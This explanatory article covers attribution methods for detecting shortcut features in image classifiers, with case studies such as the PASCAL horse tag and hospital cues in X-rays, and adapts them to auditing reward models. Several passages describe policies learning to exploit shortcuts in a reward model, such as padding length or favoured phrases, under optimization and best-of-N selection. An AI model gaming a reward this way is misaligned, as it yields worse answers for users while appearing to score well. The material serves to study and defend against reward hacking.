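# Finding exploitable features in reward models: lessons from shortcut detection in image classifiers

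## Shortcuts, attribution maps and reward models

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but that the model's builders did not intend it to use. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category such as "cow" or "car", may recognise cows by the grass around them. It then does well on pictures of cows on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach. Researchers also call shortcuts spurious features or Clever Hans strategies, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

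Reward models can also rely on shortcuts. A reward model gives a numerical score to each response that a language model writes, and developers use the scores to train the language model, called the policy. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the policy can learn to produce the shortcut instead of better answers. Vision researchers have spent more than a decade building tools to find out what an image classifier relies on, and many of those tools run on a reward model with little change. Whether the results mean the same thing for a reward model is less obvious, and depends on how each tool computes its scores and on what a reward is.

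### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. It calls the cue behind such a rule a shortcut feature. Many rules fit a given training set. Some of them also fit new data from the same source, and a smaller number keep working when the data change in some systematic way. Shortcut rules fit the training set and new data from the same source, but fail after such a change.

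In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People go by shape, but the network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

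Ordinary testing could not have exposed this. Developers usually draw the training and test sets at random from the same collection, so any coincidence in the collection ends up in both sets. Two rules that agree on every picture from that source will have the same accuracy on those pictures, no matter how many are tested.

Choosing the model with the higher test accuracy can mean choosing the one that generalizes worse. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Part of the reason was the word "Posting" in the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A second version, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on the held-out posts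 (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

The obvious remedy is to test on data where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. But building such data requires some idea of which cue to test, and explanation methods can help identify it.

### How the explanation methods compute their scores

Most of these methods produce an attribution map, which gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Attribution maps are also called saliency maps or heatmaps. Below, f(x) is the model's output for an input x with parts x₁, x₂ and so on.

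The simplest map is the input gradient. In a linear model, the size of each weight shows how strongly the matching pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates it with a linear function near one image and treats the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ as the weight of pixel i. One backward pass computes the whole map. High values mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most.

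Small changes can be a poor guide where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output goes from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit at all. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to x:

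IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution for x is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in f. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The user has to choose the baseline. Common choices are a black image for pictures and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word.

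Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

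Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to j's activation. If a neuron has relevance 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the first input receives 2 and the second receives 1. Each step preserves the total (the conservation rule), so the relevances of all the inputs sum to f(x). Lapuschkin and colleagues favor LRP over gradients because it explains the score itself rather than its local variation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different LRP maps if they are wired differently, which cannot happen with integrated gradients. This may matter little to an auditor with one fixed network. A more practical problem is that LRP has several variants, which define a "contribution" differently and can produce different maps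 of the same decision.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It switches off random subsets of the words in a text or the patches in an image, runs the model f on each altered copy z, and fits a small linear model g to the results. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and the coefficients of g serve as the explanation. LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts that the user chose to switch on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of patches can explain this label, because the tone is not confined to any one patch.

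In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user starts from a concept, such as stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations, the numbers inside the network at a chosen layer. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then check, for each zebra picture, whether nudging the activations along that vector raises the network's "zebra" score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it does. Since even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5. TCAV can test for qualities that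 have no specific location in a picture, but someone has to think of the concept first. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, two tools for reading the activations of language models, also work with directions of this kind.

Influence functions lead back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss L (the model's error) on a test input would change if one gave a training example z slightly more weight:

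influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the result by −1/n, for n training examples, approximates the effect of deleting z and retraining, without actually retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates for the 500 most influential examples closely matched the results of real retraining. The theory assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of deep networks, so for them the ranking is only approximate. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text and uses a sign convention that is easier to read, in which a positive score means that deleting the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Both versions produce a list of examples, and a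 person still has to notice what they have in common.

### A worked example

Suppose a "horse" score is f(x) = 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, where x₁ measures the outline of the body, x₂ the texture of the coat and x₃ a printed tag in the corner. A picture with x = (0.25, 1, 4) scores 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, and the tag contributes 80% of that.

| | Outline | Coat | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 1 | 2 | – |
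| LRP relevance | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Occlusion: drop in score when the input becomes 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Occlusion: drop when the input becomes its average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 |

The gradient ranks the outline first and the tag second. This ranking is accurate for small changes, but the gradient does not measure how much of the current score comes from the tag. Relevance and occlusion both measure this, as would integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros.

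The last row replaces each input with its average over the training pictures. If most of those pictures carry the tag, its average is high. With averages of 0.1, 0.5 and 3.5 for the three inputs, occlusion assigns the tag 1 point instead of 8. The model is the same, but the tag now counts as "absent" when its value is 3.5.

If the output is instead capped at 6, the raw total is still 10, but the gradient is zero for every input. LRP divides the 6 in the same proportions as before, into 0.6, 0.6 and 4.8. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero at a time, lowers the output from 6 to 2 when applied to the tag but leaves it at 6 when applied to either of the other inputs. Occlusion can also miss duplicated features. If the picture had two such tags, each worth 8 points, removing one would leave a raw total of 10 and an output of 6, so neither tag would appear to have an effect.

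### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the usual construction, in which developers remove the final layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, and train what remains to output one number for a prompt and a response. In the most common design, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer computes that number from the model's internal state at the response's last token (a word or piece of a word).

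The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) gives it as the standard basis for training:

p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 82%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which in this example is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B.

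The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, and developers set it by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shifted the scores so that the example answers written by human labellers averaged zero.

### How length comes to stand in for quality

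Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and always choose the more accurate answer, regardless of length. In each pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other. The longer answer is the more accurate one in 90 of the pairs, because careful writers include more detail.

A reward model that uses only length can still do well here. If its reward is r = b × (length in hundreds of words), the loss is lowest when σ(b) = 0.9, which gives b = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The model then ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, and about 90% of new pairs from the same source. But adding 300 words of padding to an answer raises its reward by 6.6, and the model predicts that people would prefer the padded version 99.9% of the time.

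A real reward model can also read the content, but accuracy is harder to judge than length. Suppose the model's accuracy judgment identifies the better answer in 75% of pairs, and its mistakes are independent of length. The best-fitting weights are then ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for the accuracy judgment and 2.2 for the extra 100 words. When the two disagree, the model favors the longer answer, with a predicted probability of 75%. That prediction is correct for this data, so training does not correct it. More pairs of the same kind would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

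In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) list length, formatting, verbosity and template-like phrases among the surface cues that reward models exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model in the standard way and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that grades its comparisons by difficulty. The model got 91.3% of the easy comparisons right and 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface cues are a less reliable guide to quality. Difficulty alone would pull accuracy down towards 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, so a score below that suggests that the model is following some cue that favours the wrong answer.

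### Where reward models differ from classifiers

A classifier has a separate score for each category, so an auditor can study the pictures labelled "horse" as a group. A reward model has one score for essays, computer code and refusals. TCAV counts pictures within a class, so for a reward model it needs a substitute for the class, such as all responses to one type of prompt. The arbitrary zero point is also a problem for LRP, because it means that a feature's share of a single reward means little. In the worked example, the tag supplied 8 of the 10 points. Adding 10 to every score would make that 8 of 20 without changing anything of substance for a reward model.

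The difference between two rewards does have a fixed meaning, and a feature that adds the same amount to both cancels out. If a bold heading adds 3 points to A and 3 points to B, an attribution map of A alone will highlight the heading even though it did not affect the preference for A over B. The heading may still matter when a policy is optimized against the reward model, because the policy can add one wherever it is missing. Integrated gradients explain a difference between two inputs, so the rejected response seems a natural but difficult baseline for the chosen one. The two texts have different words in different places and usually different lengths, and the points on the straight line between them do not correspond to any text.

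Attribution maps are harder to use when a shortcut has no fixed position. The best-known shortcut in an image dataset, a source tag on photographs of horses, sat in a corner of the frame, where a heatmap could show it. In text, a stock phrase may open one response and close another, and length or a confident tone has no location, like the sepia tint that LIME cannot show. Text also lacks a good equivalent of the grey square used to cover part of an image. Deleting a sentence makes the response shorter, so if the reward falls, the cause may be the lost content or the reduced length.

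Reward models and image classifiers differ most in where their inputs come from. A policy trains on the reward, so whatever raises the reward becomes more frequent, whereas nobody adds tags to photographs to raise a classifier's "horse" score. Best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, shows how quickly a feature can become more frequent. Suppose one response in 100 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that it beats every response without it. An auditor reading typical responses would see the phrase in 1% of them. With N = 16 it appears in 15% of the selected responses, with N = 100 in 63%, and with N = 500 in 99%.

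*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the harm from selecting responses with an imperfect reward model. It used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences. Under best-of-N selection, the gold score followed a curve of the form d(α − βd), where d grows with the strength of selection. This curve rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. β was much smaller for the proxy's own score, which kept rising after the gold score began to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that more data helped slowly, with the highest gain in gold score growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

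The features that matter in a reward model are exploitable reward features, which are attributes that raise the reward without making the response better and that a policy can learn to produce. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to rewards in simple games. They found that a reward function can rely on the wrong cue, and give very different outputs after a small change to the game, yet still train a policy that plays about as well as one trained on the true reward. An attribution map can show which cue the reward depends on, but not whether a policy will learn to exploit it.

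## Case reports of shortcuts in trained image classifiers

In most published cases, someone noticed something odd about a classifier, traced it to a cue in the images, and then changed the cue to see whether the output changed. The cases differ most in how strong that final test was.

### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC 2007

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to test how well programs recognise 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher-vector classifier. The Fisher-vector classifier, an older design, summarises the small local patterns in an image as one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list.

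The network's average precision across the 20 categories was 72%, against 60% for the Fisher-vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a program ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't. The network led by about 25 points on sheep but only one point on horses (81.60% against 80.45%), and Bach and colleagues asked whether the Fisher-vector classifier had really learned to recognise horses that well.

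They computed LRP heatmaps for both classifiers. The network's heatmaps covered the horse. The Fisher-vector heatmaps put almost all the relevance in the bottom-left corner of the photograph, where they found a copyright tag on close inspection. The same corner stood out when they averaged the heatmaps of many horse pictures. In a 2019 follow-up, Lapuschkin and colleagues found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images. The tagged images came from a single online collection of horse pictures, and nobody seems to have noticed the tags before.

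Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher-vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but classified the car as a horse after they pasted in the tag.

These edits covered only a few images, so the researchers also compared test photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present, while the network did about equally well on both groups. This comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the edits are, because the tagged photographs share a source and may be alike in other ways.

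Test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the test images carried the tag too. An audit of the neural network alone would also have missed it. Comparing accuracy between groups of pictures would have exposed it only if someone had already thought of the tag, and such comparisons can mislead. For example, both programs did better on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, but the heatmaps indicated that only the Fisher-vector classifier used the hurdles. The network was responding to the horses, which faced the camera in mid-jump.

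Lapuschkin and colleagues credit the network's resistance to the tag partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel". But the same network relied on the padded borders of aeroplane pictures, and other deep networks can learn to use the horse tag. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a network to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and the PASCAL horses as anomalies. It gave high scores to the tag and to bars and fences. Their evidence is the heatmaps, but the anomaly score in this design is the sum of the heatmap's entries, so the map is less likely to misrepresent the model than one computed by a separate method.

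### Wolves, huskies and snow

The wolf and husky classifier is a well-known example of a shortcut, but Ribeiro and colleagues created the shortcut deliberately. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image network. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention it alongside the horse tag as a model that learned an artifact, but don't say that the shortcut was deliberate.

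The experiment tested whether 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course would notice the shortcut. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
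| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but nearly half the students had suspected without them that the classifier was using the background. Its two mistakes may have led them to suspect this. If all ten pictures had followed the pattern in the training data, the classifier would have made no mistakes and the students would have had less evidence.

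The study had no group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from the second look. It also had no classifier without the shortcut for comparison, so a student who blamed the background in every model would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore does not estimate how often an explanation points to a shortcut that the model does not use.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

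Medical studies usually report AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

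The same network did better on the mixture than on either hospital's X-rays alone, scoring 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. Among all possible pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, about 73% combine a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. If it ranks the rest at random, its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, the AUC was 0.861.

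The researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. The differences may come from the scanner, the processing or the image compression, and unlike the horse tag, they cannot be cut out with an image editor.

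These results showed that the hospital could be identified from the X-rays, but not that the pneumonia model used this information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues varied the training data, using five groups of 20,000 patients. Each group had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

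| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at the training hospitals, the hospital was useless as a cue and the network performed about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network performed better at the hospitals it was trained on and worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than a single drop in score because the researchers controlled how useful the cue was to the network, and its performance changed accordingly.

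A test on pooled data from the two training hospitals would have hidden the shortcut. The Indiana test could have missed it too, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the confidence interval around the 0.815 was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on data from only one hospital showed no statistically significant drop in Indiana.

Using X-rays from only one hospital does not fully solve the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and the two departments had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

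Some cues appear in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at any hospital whose records include treated patients but miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

In 2020, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They took 408 positive images from a public collection drawn from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their negative images from the NIH.

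The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources as their training images, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did much worse on the other dataset.

A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models showed the same drop, as did the original models when the researchers counted only Spanish X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19 as positive, which made the two datasets' labels more alike. These checks were reasonable because scores can fall even without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67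 on another from the same institution.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues using expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. Some of the resulting maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, or the shoulders. They then trained a second type of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. Such redrawings show how the two groups of images differ, but a classifier may not use those differences. Here the classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the redrawn images, so their main cues were among the altered features.

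DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so as a control they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners also raised the odds, by a factor of about 700. The controls are convincing for these images, though the published figures for the marker swap come from one pair.

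Even the test on outside data probably understated the problem, because a cue that predicts the diagnosis in both datasets does not lower the outside score. The networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and the difference in how patients were positioned appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

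Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks, called "detectives", that each respond to one cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can only detect shortcuts based on cues for which somebody has trained a detective. One year into the pandemic, a review found few models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

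### Surgical ink in melanoma detection

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it, so ink may be more common in training pictures of melanoma than of harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, suspected that this had affected a commercially available neural network and tested it on pictures of the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink.

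The network correctly classified 84.1% of the harmless moles as benign without ink, but only 45.8% with ink. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked pictures, the figure rose to 97.2%. Each lesion served as its own control, so the marked and unmarked pictures are close to ideal counterfactual pairs (two versions of an input that differ in only one attribute). The cropping also removed some of the surrounding skin, which may be why the network did better on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones.

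The network caught 95.7% of melanomas without ink and 100% with it, so anyone checking only that rate would have seen an improvement. The ink did harm only by increasing false positives. An attribution map could have raised the suspicion that the network was relying on ink, but the researchers already suspected this from knowing how clinics work, so they went straight to the intervention.

### Models trained without labels

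Many classifiers now start with a model that has learned from images without category labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train a small classifier on these representations. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in the underlying model, since every classifier built on it could inherit them. Reward models also start from an existing model, so they could inherit shortcuts in the same way.

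A COVID-19 detector built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions, had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the positive and negative classes. The NIH X-rays in the test set were all negative, and the detector got every one right. But it wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 negative X-rays from the other source (40%) as positive.

A model trained without labels has no "COVID-19" score to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between pairs of images instead. The similarity of two images x and x′ is the dot product of their representations, Σₖ Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′). Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP for each number Φₖ in both images and multiplies the results, which gives a score to every pair of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the high scores connected pieces of printed text. Finding this connection required neither the diagnosis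 nor the source of the images, whereas the 40% error rate could be found only by someone who knew each X-ray's source.

Researchers found similar problems in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns from images and captions on the internet, matched pictures of two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the trucks themselves but matched pictures of fish by the people holding them. The researchers then changed the test pictures so that the cue no longer helped.

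| Task and change | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, with a logo added to every picture | CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| | CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| | Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Fish, using only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| | Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| | Ordinary supervised network | 86.2% | 84.2% |

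The truck result is more convincing than the fish result. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the suspected cue, and it recovered almost completely when they removed the features that respond to text. The fish test used different photographs instead of edited versions of the same ones, and pictures of people with fish may be harder for other reasons, since the supervised network also lost two points on them.

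Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. For example, CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and text in an image helps it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person near the centre is a reliable cue for this. The argument is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different data, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

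Their last example shows how a heatmap can give false confidence. They examined a detector of manufacturing defects that measures how far a product photograph is from its nearest neighbours among pictures of sound products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and wrongly flagged products, was 0.92. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some relevance scattered over the background that a reader could easily have dismissed as noise.

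The researchers then split the explanation by spatial frequency, from fine detail to broad shapes, and found that much of the background relevance came from the finest detail, which depended on how the software shrank the photographs. When they switched to a better resizing method that smooths the image, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input fixed most of this, with F1 scores of 0.94 before the switch and 0.93 after it. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the defects and found that every detector it tested relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

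### Why the cases give no detection rate

These studies report successes, because a team that examines heatmaps and finds no shortcut usually has nothing to publish. The published cases therefore can't show whether researchers have found most of the shortcuts in the models they examined or only one in a hundred. They also can't show how often a suspicious heatmap turned out to be a false alarm, because false alarms are rarely published either.

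The published shortcuts are probably not typical. Tags, snow, ink and printed letters are easy to name once someone has seen them, and most of them occupy a definite part of the picture. Researchers found sharpness and fine grain only when they used tools suited to them. In one documented miss, Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL categories by hand and overlooked the aeroplane borders, which they discovered later by clustering the heatmaps. To estimate how often a method misses a shortcut or reports one that is not there, researchers need models whose shortcuts are known in advance, which they usually get by planting the shortcuts themselves.

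## Clustering explanations across a whole dataset

It is hard to notice a pattern across hundreds of heatmaps when reading them one at a time, because the reader has to remember the earlier ones. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their follow-up on the horse tag, automates the comparison. It groups similar heatmaps within a class, and a person then looks at a few examples from each group. Because it compares heatmaps instead of photographs, it can group two very different pictures together if the model relied on the same region in both.

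### How the clustering works

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most like it, which produces a graph of neighbours.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, estimate the number of groups from them, and assign each heatmap to a group.
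5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what the pictures in each have in common and whether the model ought to be using it.

The graph is a matrix W of ones and zeros, where wᵢⱼ = 1 if heatmap j is among the k nearest neighbours of heatmap i, or i is among those of j. For n heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used k = log n. Let dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ be the number of links that heatmap i has, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. The Laplacian is then

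L = D − W

To see why its eigenvalues count the groups, give each heatmap i a number vᵢ. Then

vᵀLv = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

This is zero only if every pair of linked heatmaps has the same number. In a connected graph, all the numbers must then be equal. In a graph with m separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, and L has exactly m eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so their eigenvalues are small instead of zero. The estimated number of groups is the number of eigenvalues before the first large jump, called the eigengap.

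Suppose six pictures of horses have 90%, 80%, 85%, 15%, 10% and 5% of their relevance in the bottom-left corner, and k = 2. The nearest neighbours of each of the first three heatmaps are the other two, and the same holds for the last three. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with a jump after the second, so there are two groups.

Now suppose the third picture has only 50% of its relevance in the corner. Its nearest neighbours are then the second and fourth pictures, which links the two groups. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, and the jump still comes after the second. The eigenvector for 0.44 is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). Its signs match the two groups, and the two entries closest to zero belong to the pictures on the boundary. SpRAy assigns heatmaps to groups by running an ordinary clustering algorithm, such as k-means, on eigenvector entries like these.

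The eigengap disappears as clusters overlap more. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew points from four bell curves centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 they were no longer all zero, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8 there was no distinct gap. A class without an eigengap may therefore still contain several overlapping strategies.

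### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

SpRAy found four strategies behind the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decisions. One group of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two groups both highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Presumably the tag produced two groups because resizing the photographs to the same dimensions puts it in different grid cells. SpRAy could not identify the cause these two groups shared, so a person had to notice it.

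Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups. The largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The same was true of the neural network's heatmaps for horses, as expected of a model that did not use the tag.

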